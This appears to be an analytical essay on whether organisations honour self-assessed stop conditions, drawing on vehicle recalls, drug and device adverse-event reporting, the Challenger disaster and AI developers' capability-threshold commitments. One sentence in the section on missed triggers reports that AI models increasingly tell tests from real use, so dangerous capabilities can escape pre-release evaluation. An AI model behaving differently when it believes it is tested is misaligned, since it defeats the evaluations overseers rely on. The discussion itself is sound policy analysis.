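# Do organizations reliably trip their own self-assessed stop conditions?

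## What a self-assessed stop condition is, and how to tell whether one was honoured

A self-assessed stop condition is a rule that requires a firm to give up or suspend something it is otherwise allowed to do if a stated event, the trigger, occurs. The firm itself judges whether the trigger has occurred. It trips the condition when it finds that the trigger has occurred and then stops as the rule requires.

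American vehicle law has worked this way for decades. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a carmaker that determines that a defect is related to safety to report it to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and set out a plan to fix it. Dealers may not sell or lease new vehicles that have the defect. Warranty claims and service reports go to the carmaker, so it is usually the first to have to judge whether a defect exists.

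Developers of the most capable AI models began to write comparable rules for themselves in late 2023. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls these rules if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, such as the ability to guide a novice in building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must have stated safeguards in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. The triggering capability is called a capability threshold. In both industries, the firm that judges whether to stop also pays for stopping, which is reason enough to ask how often and how promptly firms conclude that they have met their own stop conditions.

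### Rules that resemble it

A regulator can enforce a limit with the same trigger and the same stop, but then the firm doesn't judge whether the limit has been reached. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* sets out the grounds on which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, may end its approval of a drug, including clinical experience showing that the drug is unsafe. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an imminent hazard to public health, approval is suspended before the hearing. Rule text issued in January by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) requires the department to immediately restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit to test self-driving cars if the department determines that the testing poses an imminent hazard.

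A duty to report requires a firm to hand over information but doesn't change its permission to operate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives a manufacturer 15 calendar days to tell the FDA of any adverse event that is both serious (such as death, hospitalisation or lasting disability) and unexpected (not on the drug's current label). The manufacturer may deny that the report is an admission that the drug caused the harm, and it continues to sell the drug. California's former rule on self-driving cars, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required companies to file a yearly summary of disengagements, which were occasions when the self-driving system was switched off because it had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over. The rule set no number of disengagements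 at which testing had to end.

An adverse event report does not by itself end a drug's approval, and a disengagement report did not by itself end a company's permit. The reports inform decisions that the FDA and the DMV make. Both kinds of report are still useful evidence about self-assessment, because the firm must classify an event in a way that may count against it, and must do so far more often than it has to consider a recall or a withdrawal.

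A general promise to be careful names no trigger. If a company only promises to put safety first, nobody can later show that it passed the point where it should have stopped. The difference between a promise and a stop condition is one of degree, because a trigger can be worded so loosely that it is little more than a promise. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace shows how to make a trigger more precise. One dangerous AI capability it describes is advice that would give a malicious actor a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Its notes suggest a chance above 10 percent, and an actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The notes don't define how much damage counts as catastrophic.

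Many real rules combine self-assessment with outside judgement. A vehicle defect becomes reportable when either the manufacturer or the head of NHTSA determines that it is related to safety, so the agency can make the determination if the firm does not. Drug withdrawals are harder to classify. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA can approve a drug on early signs of benefit and require the company to run a further study to confirm them. If the study fails to do so, the agency may withdraw approval. The legal finding is therefore the FDA's, based on evidence the company produces. But a company can also take a drug off the market on its own judgement, and the agency can ask it to. RAPS's *Marketing Authorization Transfers, Renewals, and Administrative Changes*, a chapter for people who handle regulatory filings,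 describes withdrawals that the FDA initiates without the company's cooperation as "relatively rare". Drug withdrawals are included here because the company's agreement matters a great deal in practice.

### Five steps from the event to the stop

A self-assessed stop condition takes effect only if the firm does five things. It must observe the relevant facts, record them where others in the firm can find them, formally decide whether they meet the condition, disclose that decision to whoever has a right to it, and stop. A firm can hold strong evidence for years without making the formal decision.

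Suppose a company rents out electric scooters under a city permit. If the company finds that a model's brakes are prone to fail, the permit requires it to tell the city and take that model off the streets. One model's brakes fail in heavy rain.

The company might never observe this because its mechanics test brakes only in a dry workshop. They log every test faithfully, and the safety committee correctly concludes that the log shows no sign of trouble. Or the mechanics might see the failures but log each repair as routine maintenance, so the committee again finds no sign of trouble. In a third case, the log contains forty clearly labelled brake failures, but the committee blames careless riders. In a fourth, the committee decides that the brakes are prone to fail and pulls the scooters within a day, but tells the city that they are away for winter servicing, so a neighbouring city with the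 same model never learns of the fault. Finally, the company might observe, record and recognise the fault and notify the city the same afternoon, but leave the scooters on the street for six weeks until new parts arrive.

The firm knows the condition has been met only in the last two versions. The first two can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and outsiders can't distinguish them from a stop condition that works, because an error at an early step makes the later steps look correct.

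When a legal deadline starts therefore matters as much as its length. The drug manufacturer has 15 days from when it first receives the information. The carmaker has only five working days, but they start when someone "has determined" the defect to be safety related. On that wording alone, a carmaker could debate a defect for three years, report it four days after deciding it was safety related, and still meet the deadline.

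Each rule provides some protection for the earlier steps. A carmaker's defect report must include a chronology of the main events that led to the determination, including warranty claims and field reports with the dates they arrived. An outsider can use it to measure how long the firm held the evidence, although the firm writes the chronology itself, after the fact. The drug rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covers even earlier steps. Manufacturers must have written procedures for receiving and evaluating reports of harm, promptly review information from any source, and keep their records, including raw data, for ten years. Some steps still depend on the firm's judgement. For example, an event from a post-approval study needs a 15-day report only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

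### What "reliably" could mean

The most natural measure is the share of triggers that the company finds. If ten scooter models have dangerous brakes and the company finds seven, the share is 70 percent. The other three are missed triggers. Triggers found late also count as missed.

Delay can be measured from the day the hazard arose, the day the firm first had evidence of it, or the day of the determination. Starting from the first includes time when nobody could have known about the hazard, and starting from the last leaves out any time the firm spent avoiding a decision. The time between first evidence and determination reveals the most about a firm's conduct, but measuring it also depends the most on the firm's own files. Average delays can be misleading. If a company takes a month to decide each of nine cases and eight years to decide the tenth, its average delay is under a year, but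 nearly all the harm may come from the tenth.

A firm that stopped at every complaint would find all its triggers but would also withdraw many sound products, so a high share found means little without the number of false alarms. For AI models, the difference between a correct finding and a false alarm is deliberately unclear. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that tests for dangerous capabilities generally use tasks easier than those the real danger would involve, and that a commitment can take effect when the tests suggest the threshold is near. A company that acts at that point has found only that its model may be close to the threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices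 develop biological weapons. Such a decision is cautious, but it cannot be judged right or wrong the way a finding about a brake can.

The last question is whether the organization stopped after the finding. The official record can contain surprisingly little about the finding itself. When the FDA believes that a drug has a serious problem, it may ask the company to give up its right to a hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. If the company agrees, the notice ending the approval includes a brief summary of both sides' views of the reasons. A company may also ask the FDA to withdraw approval because it no longer sells the drug. Anyone who counts withdrawals as evidence of self-policing has to distinguish firms that found a danger from those that agreed to an FDA request and those that had already stopped selling the drug.

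### The denominator problem

Outsiders can almost never calculate the share of triggers that firms find, because they would need to know the total number of triggers. They see the conditions that firms tripped and the violations that somebody caught, but not the triggers that passed unnoticed.

Suppose that twenty triggers occur in an industry over ten years. Firms find eight, a regulator catches four that the firms missed, and nobody notices the other eight. An outsider can count only twelve triggers and will calculate that firms found 8 out of 12, or 67 percent, when the true figure is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. The visible rate is too high whenever some triggers go unnoticed by everyone, so most published rates of this kind are upper limits on the share that firms find. Similarly, the number of violations that outsiders catch is a lower limit on the number that firms miss.

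Comparisons between industries are distorted most. If the same industry had a weaker regulator, which caught one missed trigger instead of four, the visible rate would rise to 8 out of 9, or 89 percent, even though the firms behaved no differently. Better policing therefore makes firms look worse, and an industry with no policing will show a rate of 100 percent.

The ceiling also depends on sorting the visible cases correctly. If a regulator opens an investigation a few weeks before a firm would have acted anyway, the case is wrongly counted against the firm. The opposite error is probably harder to detect. A firm that hears an investigation is coming may act first and be counted as having found the problem by itself.

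Learning about *m* requires an outside check, meaning a person or data source beyond the firm's control that can show whether the trigger occurred. A complaint or an accident report can expose a particular missed trigger, but complaints do not arrive at random, so they give no sound estimate of how many remain. An audit of randomly chosen records can give one, provided that the firm recorded the events. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a process by which police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a self-driving car commits a moving violation. Like complaints, these notices can expose particular missed triggers, and they do not depend on the manufacturer's own account of the driving.

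With AI models, even the company may be unaware of some missed triggers. A defective brake eventually fails in use, but a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until a user prompts the model in the right way. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, it will probably never be possible to fully rule out such a capability in a given model, because different prompts, further training or additional tools might bring it out. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An AI company can therefore test its models in good faith, report all the results and still be wrong about whether it has crossed its own threshold.

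### The cases side by side

The evidence comes from five cases that differ in nearly every respect that bears on a firm's judgement. The disengagement row describes a reporting system that California has now abandoned. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Rules adopted in April 2026 replace the disengagement reports with reports on events such as system failures and immobilised vehicles.

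Vehicle defects are the only case with a published penalty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* allows a fine of up to $27,874 for each violation, counts each vehicle separately, and caps the total for a related series of violations at $139,356,994. The maximum fine therefore stops rising once a defect affects about 5,000 vehicles.

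| Case | Who wrote the rule | Who judges | What permission ends | Who can check | Penalty for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug events | FDA | The manufacturer, on whether an event is serious and unexpected | None by itself; reports feed the FDA's decision on approval | FDA, from the firm's records and from reports that reach the agency by other routes | FDA may withdraw approval of the drug |
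| Drug withdrawals | Congress and FDA | FDA in law; the company, if it withdraws the drug voluntarily | Approval to market the drug | FDA and its outside advisers | Loss of approval, including for untrue statements in the application |
| Vehicle defects | Congress and NHTSA | The manufacturer or NHTSA | Sale and lease of new vehicles with the defect | NHTSA, vehicle owners | Up to $27,874 per violation and $139,356,994 per related series |
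| Disengagements (California, until 2026) | California DMV | The test driver and the company, on whether safety required a takeover | None by itself; reports feed the DMV's decision on the permit | DMV, through collision reports and requests for data | DMV may suspend or revoke the testing permit |
| AI capability thresholds | Mostly the company itself | The company | Release or further development of a model without the stated safeguards | Outside testers, where the company gives them access | Usually none in law |

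The AI row differs most from the others. No agency issued the permission that ends when a company stops, so in most places no agency can revoke it, and the company gives up something the law would have allowed. The company can also rewrite the rule. Some commitments may contain what the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls an escape clause, which releases the company if a competitor without such commitments comes close to building a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

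## Why a firm might or might not find against itself

A firm that judges its own stop condition has to weigh the cost of stopping against the cost of carrying on when the danger may be real. A small model makes the comparison exact. Suppose the firm believes with probability *p* that the trigger has occurred. Stopping costs it *S* in lost sales, repairs and delay. If the trigger has occurred and the firm carries on, it bears a harm *h* in any case, for example because customers abandon a product that keeps failing. Outsiders also find out with probability *d*, and the firm then pays a penalty *F*. Carrying on therefore costs *p*(*dF* + *h*) on average, and the firm stops only if

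*p* > *S* / (*dF* + *h*).

Suppose that *d* is 0.5 and that, in millions of dollars, *S* is 100, *h* is 100 and *F* is 165, the maximum civil penalty Ford agreed to in 2024 over late recalls. If the trigger has occurred, carrying on costs 0.5 × 165 + 100 = 182.5 on average. The firm therefore stops only if it thinks the probability that the trigger has occurred is above 100/182.5, or about 55 percent, so it carries on if it thinks the chance is even.

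If the cost of stopping doubles to 200, the required belief becomes 110 percent, so the firm carries on even when it is certain. More testing would not change its decision. A firm that is certain would stop only if the penalty rose above 200 or the chance of discovery rose above 61 percent.

The harm *h* counts only the harm that falls on the firm. If the harm to everyone came to 1,000, a decision-maker who counted all of it would stop, at a cost of 100, whenever its belief was above 10 percent. A firm whose belief is between 10 and 55 percent carries on when it ought to stop, even though it has read the evidence correctly.

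Firms sometimes make such calculations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), describes a Ford memo about a flaw in the Pinto, a small car. Ford officials compared the cost of a redesign with the expected cost of accidents, valuing each life at $200,000, and kept the flawed design because it was cheaper. But Vaughan also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. The model is more useful for showing what a firm has an incentive to do than for describing how its managers make decisions.

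### When disclosure pays

Economists have mostly studied when a violator will turn itself in, which is a related question. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, let a violator choose between reporting its act for a reduced penalty, *R*, and keeping quiet at the risk of the full one. The violator has reason to report if *R* is no more than *dF*. With the figures above, the reduced penalty can be at most 82.5, half the full amount. If the chance of discovery were only 10 percent, it could be at most 16.5, a discount of 90 percent. The less likely the authority is to discover a violation, the larger the discount it has to offer. If it sets *R* equal to *dF*, violators expect to pay the same as they would without the discount, so the discount doesn't encourage violations, and the authority saves the cost of investigating those who report.

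Under a stop condition, a firm that owns up bears the cost of stopping as well as any penalty. If it is certain that the condition has been met, it compares the cost of stopping plus the reduced penalty (*S* + *R*) with the cost of keeping quiet (*dF* + *h*), which is 182.5 here. If stopping costs 100, the firm does better by disclosing as long as the reduced penalty is below 82.5. If stopping costs 200, it does better by keeping quiet even if the authority forgives the whole penalty, so leniency alone can't produce disclosure.

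In Kaplow and Shavell's model, every violator reports. They offer three explanations for why many real violators don't: the discount for reporting is too small, the violator underestimates the penalty or doesn't realise it has broken a rule, or it knows its violation would be unusually hard to detect. They think actual discounts are often too small. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that a firm that doesn't report cleans up only when the authority catches it. The loss from not reporting is therefore greatest where the firm could still repair the damage.

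All of this assumes that the firm knows what it has done. In the model in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), a firm must pay to find out whether it is complying, and investigating raises the chance that the regulator will catch it, because the work leaves behind documents and informed employees. For example, a costly review by the Coors Brewing Company found that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed them, the state of Colorado sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have discovered.

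Suppose the regulator catches 30 percent of violators that have investigated themselves and 15 percent of those that haven't. If a violation does harm of 100, a fine of 333 gives a firm that has investigated an expected fine of 100, so it has the right incentive to fix what it found. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only 50. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that, because of this difference, firms facing ordinary fines will investigate themselves too little.

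Their solution is to charge less when there are signs that the firm looked. Suppose revealing documents turn up in 70 percent of cases against firms that investigated and 20 percent of cases against firms that didn't. A fine of one and a third times the harm where there is a document, and eight times the harm where there is none, gives both kinds of firm an expected fine equal to the harm. (The article prints the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums balance only at one and a third.)

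In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered to reduce fines for firms that disclosed their own violations. It would waive all of the part of a fine based on the violation's gravity if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60, among other conditions. If a firm met the other conditions but found the violation another way, the agency would waive 75 percent of that part. The offer excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, which are the ones a stop condition is mainly meant to catch. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that firms may disclose small harms to draw attention away from large ones.

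Evidence from American states suggests that the size of the reward matters. Guerrero and Innes compared state laws and toxic pollution between 1989 and 2003. Limited immunity for firms that audited and reported themselves tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it because firms had less reason to prevent violations. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, shows in theory that promising gentler future enforcement increases auditing and disclosure but, under reasonable conditions, can also displace deliberate compliance. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of the EPA's policy, concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but doesn't eliminate them, because firms respond to the discount only while the threat of discovery is credible.

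### Bias without dishonesty

The belief *p* comes from people who may strongly prefer one answer. Kunda (1990), a psychologist, argues that people who want to be accurate reason in the ways they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion reason in the ways most likely to yield it. This can happen without anyone lying. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) says in an aside that researchers do it too, accepting results that confirm a hypothesis more or less at face value and searching contrary results for flaws. Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of if-then commitments, has described pressure on AI companies' assessments of their own models.

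Uneven scrutiny can do a lot of damage even when every step looks careful. Suppose a test detects a true trigger 80 percent of the time. The firm accepts a reassuring result after one run, but runs the test three times when the result is unwelcome and lets the finding stand only if all three runs agree. If the runs are independent, the firm now detects a true trigger with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. (If the same flaw tends to spoil every run, the loss is smaller.)

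The staff involved could defend this procedure in good faith. If a single run gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, three runs that must all agree give one only 0.1 percent of the time, so the firm can truthfully say that it has almost eliminated false alarms. The problem comes from repeating only the tests that give bad results. If the firm instead ran every test three times, whatever the first result, and went with the majority, it would detect 90 percent of true triggers and raise false alarms in about 3 percent of harmless cases, which is better than a single run on both counts.

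Drug makers have done something very like this. When a batch fails a laboratory test, the manufacturer must investigate, which may include retesting. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) reports that inspectors found firms repeating a test until the batch passed and then disregarding the failure without scientific justification, a practice known as "testing into compliance". According to the trade journal BioPharm International, such misuse of retests comes partly from poor training in mathematics and partly from unethical efforts to avoid discarding batches. An outsider would find it hard to tell which of these causes was responsible.

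The FDA's remedy is for firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result. A later pass doesn't cancel the original failure unless the investigation finds a laboratory error. Averaging can also hide a failure. If a batch must measure between 90 and 110 percent, and it first measures 89 and then 90 and 91 on retesting, the average passes even though the retests tend to confirm the failure.

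Still, an unwelcome result is sometimes wrong. In another of the FDA's examples, a batch first tests at 89.5 percent, seven retests all come out close to 99, and a thorough investigation finds no fault in the laboratory or the factory. The firm might reasonably release that batch. A rule against questioning bad results would produce false alarms, so the safeguard has to be a procedure the firm chose before it saw the result.

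### How warning signs become normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets had failed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

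The official inquiry blamed production pressure and managers who broke rules. After studying the records, Vaughan concluded that the accident came from mistakes, not misconduct. She attributes it to the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept repeated departures from what they expected. Booster damage had appeared on earlier flights. Each time, engineers first treated it as an increased risk, then analysed it, found what looked like a local cause, fixed that and declared the risk acceptable. Most flights came back without such damage, which made each incident look isolated. Engineers also judged new damage against their earlier decisions, so the amount they would accept grew without anyone deciding on a large increase.

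Vaughan gives two further reasons why nobody broke the pattern. Cost and schedule pressure discouraged engineers from halting for long to run more tests, and following every procedure reassured them that their assessments were sound. Senior officials oversaw a vehicle with 60 million parts and depended on what each working group told them. On the eve of the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. The engineers lacked a convincing analysis, although the data for one existed. After the disaster, two investigators who weren't engineers compared all the earlier launches and found that cold correlated with damage.

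This seriously challenges the decision model. A higher penalty changes how sure a firm should be that it has met a trigger before it stops, but it does little if people no longer see the warning signs as evidence of a trigger. Vaughan therefore wants regulators to supplement punishment with changes to how organisations work, including frequent visits by outsiders who have not absorbed the organisation's idea of what is normal.

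Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that the word "mistake" hides choices that particular people were responsible for, and that Vaughan's own evidence contradicts her. Vaughan records that senior officials purposely weakened NASA's internal safety system. NASA had chosen Thiokol's booster although it ranked last of four on engineering design. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, pointed out that engineers hadn't designed the O-rings to erode, so erosion was a sign of failure, not evidence of a safety margin.

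Allinson argues persuasively that people were responsible, since they chose the schedule, the budget and the design and could have chosen differently. But this does not refute Vaughan's account of how engineers came to accept the damage, and a decision to cut safety staff may well allow a false sense of normality to last. A harder problem for her theory is that it rests largely on one public agency, studied because it suffered a disaster. Organisations also dismiss anomalies that really are harmless, but those cases are rarely written about.

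### What pulls the other way

Firms do sometimes find against themselves, for reasons the model can account for. One is that the law can penalise silence separately from the harm. Kaplow and Shavell note that under American law, failing to report a release of hazardous substances can bring fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself, and that federal sentencing guidelines treat organisations more harshly if they don't report their offences.

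A firm can hurt its reputation by hiding a danger, which risks a worse scandal later and adds to *F*, or by admitting it, which may frighten customers away now and adds to *S*. Fear of disgrace discourages hiding most when discovery is likely. It may weigh heavily on individual managers, who have jobs and social standing to lose, but Vaughan notes that nobody had tested whether this makes them easier to deter than street criminals. She also cites research in which managers took fewer risks as the possible losses grew, so a firm may be more cautious about a catastrophe than its expected cost alone would suggest.

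Staff who care about safety also change the calculation, because they count harm to other people. In the earlier example where stopping costs the firm 200, no amount of evidence is enough. If the firm's managers give a weight of 100 to injuries that the firm would never pay for, the required belief falls from 110 percent to 71 percent. Employees can also raise *d* by going to the regulator, and fear of this may be enough to sway managers who don't share their concern.

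Professional duty seems to matter too. Vaughan cites a comparison of pharmacists in which those who thought of themselves mainly as business people were more likely to break the rules than those who held to professional norms. The comparison can't show that the norms caused the difference. A professional's judgement also has little effect if someone else makes the decision. Thiokol's engineers, for example, argued against the launch and were overruled. According to Allinson, senior NASA managers later testified under oath that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the engineers' resistance.

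## Recording and reporting harm from medicines

Safety staff at a drug company decide thousands of times a year whether a report about a patient has to reach the regulator within 15 days. This is a much smaller decision than calling off a launch, which Thiokol's engineers had to persuade their managers to do. Sending the report stops no sales and admits no fault, so the firm loses almost nothing by sending it. If firms judge promptly against themselves anywhere, we would expect them to do so here.

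### From the patient to the regulator

People who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to the FDA or to the manufacturer, and most choose the manufacturer. In *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, Andrews (2015) quotes a researcher's estimate that only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports in 2013 went directly to the FDA. The agency depended on the drugs' own manufacturers to pass on the rest.

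The manufacturer has to decide whether the liver failure was serious and unexpected, but not whether the drug caused it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a harmful event that accompanies the use of a drug counts even if nobody blames the drug. The outcome usually shows whether an event is serious, but the rule also covers events that endanger a patient without causing death or a hospital stay, such as an allergic attack that needs intensive treatment in an emergency room. For those events, the rule relies on "appropriate medical judgment".

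An event can be unexpected even if the label mentions something similar. If the label lists only raised liver enzymes, for example, liver failure is unexpected because it is more severe. The 15-day rule doesn't apply to liver failure if the label already lists it, however many patients suffer it.

This classification greatly affects how soon a company must report an event. Other events go into periodic reports, which the manufacturer sends quarterly for three years after approval and yearly after that. Including the time allowed for preparing these reports, a company that classes an event as non-serious can take about four months to report it for a new drug and about 14 months for an older one. After sending an expedited report, the company must keep investigating and pass on anything new within a further 15 days, so the first report can be incomplete.

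European law also gives companies 15 days to report any serious suspected reaction, inside or outside the EU, counted from the day they learn of it. It makes no exception for reactions that the label already lists, so the company doesn't have to judge whether a reaction is listed. Companies have 90 days to report non-serious reactions within the EU. Someone at the company must still read each report and recognise that it describes a suspected reaction.

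### From many reports to a signal

One report proves little, because people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Regulators look for a signal, a pattern suggesting that a drug may be causing harm and deserves investigation. The reports don't show how many people take the drug, so regulators can't use them to work out how often its users suffer liver failure, for example. A common method instead compares the share of the drug's reports that mention liver failure with the share for other drugs.

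Suppose 40 of the 2,000 reports about the diabetes drug, or 2 percent, describe liver failure, compared with 0.5 percent of reports about all other drugs. The ratio is 4, and analysts often follow up when it is 2 or more. They then read the individual cases. The American report has fields for whether the reaction eased when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it returned when the patient started again. A reaction that returns is much better evidence of a cause than timing alone.

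Now suppose the manufacturer sends 98.75 percent of its reports on time, but the 25 late ones are all among the 40 reports of liver failure. The FDA sees 15 cases of liver failure among 1,975 reports, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and the signal disappears until the late reports arrive.

### A decade of late reports

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, measured how often manufacturers met the 15-day deadline. They checked how long manufacturers took to get each initial report to the FDA, using reports the agency had classed as expedited between January 2004 and June 2014. There were 1,613,079 of these, according to Healio's *Reporting of serious AEs to FDA often delayed by drug companies* (2015). Manufacturers were late with 160,383 of them, or 9.94 percent, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse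 drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), and 40,464 of the late reports involved a death.

About 5.3 percent of all reports took 16 to 90 days, 2.2 percent took 91 to 180 days, and 2.5 percent took longer. Nearly half of the late reports therefore took more than three months, and a quarter took more than six.

Manufacturers were late more often with reports of deaths than with other reports. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* gives the on-time rate as 88.3 percent for reports that involved a death and 90.7 percent for the others. This difference accounts for little of the lateness, though it attracted the most attention. If manufacturers had reported deaths as promptly as other events, roughly 8,000 or 9,000 fewer reports would have been late, about one in twenty of the late reports.

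### Why reports of deaths took longer

Firms may have held back the most damaging news to protect their profits. In Schmidt's *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*, Karaca-Mandic describes this as one extreme possibility. A more innocent explanation is that deaths may take longer to check. A spokesperson for PhRMA, the American drug makers' association, told HealthDay (2015) that companies must investigate reports before passing them on, and often go back to the patient or doctor for more information.

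Ma and colleagues accepted that deaths might be reported late because they are harder to verify, but pointed out that the rule gives manufacturers no extra time for this. A company can report what it knows and send the rest later, as Karaca-Mandic recommended. The link between death and delay remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between reports. MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* lists these as the patient's age, sex and weight, any other drugs taken, who made the report, and whether it was on paper or electronic. None of these measures how hard a death is to verify, so the adjustment doesn't rule out that explanation.

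About half of the gap between deaths and other events comes from reports that took more than 90 days. Checking facts with a hospital could take a few weeks, but it is a weak explanation for a six-month delay. Long delays don't prove concealment, though, because a report can also sit for months in a department that doesn't recognise it as a safety report.

### What the study could not count

The researchers could count only the reports that manufacturers eventually sent and that the FDA classed as expedited. According to Andrews, a company can escape the deadline by downgrading an event to less than serious or by misstating the date it received the report. These figures would not reveal either practice. The FDA had sent companies letters complaining about both. HealthDay mentions a 2010 letter to Actelion Pharmaceuticals over its failure to report about 3,500 patient deaths.

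Nobody knows how common such practices were, but if manufacturers had wrongly classed just one further event as non-serious for every ten expedited reports in the study, the true on-time rate would be about 82 percent. The 90 percent figure is therefore an upper limit, as are other rates that count only visible cases.

Far more harm is never reported to the manufacturer. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported. Underreporting can be this high without any dishonesty by a firm, because patients and doctors may not recognise or report a reaction.

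The 15-day deadline also covers only the last part of the time between the start of a reaction and the FDA's receipt of the report. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the whole interval. For previously unknown reactions to varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, the median was 173 days, and it fell to 57 after the FDA issued an advisory. People probably report a reaction sooner once they know to look for it, so a late report can delay the warning that would have prompted other reports.

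### Makers of medical devices

In a newer study, published in *The BMJ* in March 2025, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined reports about medical devices such as infusion pumps and glucose monitors. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The researchers analysed 4,432,548 initial reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

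BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* opens with a count of over 1.2 million late reports, but 685,094 of those had missing or invalid dates. Going by the dates manufacturers gave, 71 percent of all reports were on time and 13.5 percent were late. The remaining 15.5 percent lacked valid dates and could have been either, so the on-time rate is between 71 and 86 percent. Two-thirds of the reports known to be late took more than six months.

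Device makers reported 7 percent of deaths late, compared with 13 percent of injuries and 14 percent of malfunctions. This is the reverse of the pattern for medicines, and it is some evidence against the idea that deaths always take longer to verify. The comparison is imperfect because device makers have twice as long to report as drug makers and, as MedTech Dive notes, many deaths appear in the database as injuries or malfunctions. But manufacturers were late more often with riskier devices. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent were late for the highest-risk class and 6.9 percent for the lowest.

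Three companies out of more than 3,000 accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. Becton Dickinson accounted for 25.2 percent, Medtronic for 19.5 percent and Dentsply for 10.1 percent. Half of all late reports involved just 13 devices.

Medical Device Network reports that the average late rate per manufacturer was 23.4 percent, well above the 16 percent for all reports with usable dates. Companies that file few reports must therefore often have been late too, although they accounted for few of the late reports.

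Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7 percent of the late reports. Its maker had steadily filed reports on time, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. For years before that, the FDA could have concluded from the company's reports that it met its deadlines.

A batch of late reports can mean that a company had withheld them, or that it had only recently searched for unreported cases. Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records, which followed an inspection in March 2020. If so, the company's rate of late reports rose because it searched its files, and a competitor that never searched would have a lower rate. Because the review came after an inspection, it is poor evidence that the company would have found the cases unprompted.

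### The reports that Roche had not evaluated

In a similar case in 2012, British inspectors made a routine check of how the Swiss drug maker Roche handled safety reports. The European Medicines Agency (2012), which coordinates the supervision of medicines in the EU, announced that Roche had identified some 80,000 reports about medicines sold in the United States that it had never evaluated as possible adverse reactions. They included 15,161 reports of deaths. Some dated back to 1997, according to Drug Discovery News.

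The reports came from a programme that helped American patients with insurance and the supply of their medicines. It recorded every participant's death, whatever the cause, because it had to manage reimbursement and shipments. Many of these patients may have died of the illness the drug was treating. But Wise (2012), in *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*, notes that Roche had the reports and never entered them in its global safety database, where its safety staff would have assessed them.

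The inspection also found problems with the evaluation and reporting of about 23,000 suspected reactions from Roche's reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials. The European Medicines Agency gave Roche until 27 June, six days after the announcement, to submit a plan for evaluating every outstanding case. In October 2012, at the European Commission's request, the agency opened a formal inquiry into whether Roche had broken its reporting duties for 19 medicines.

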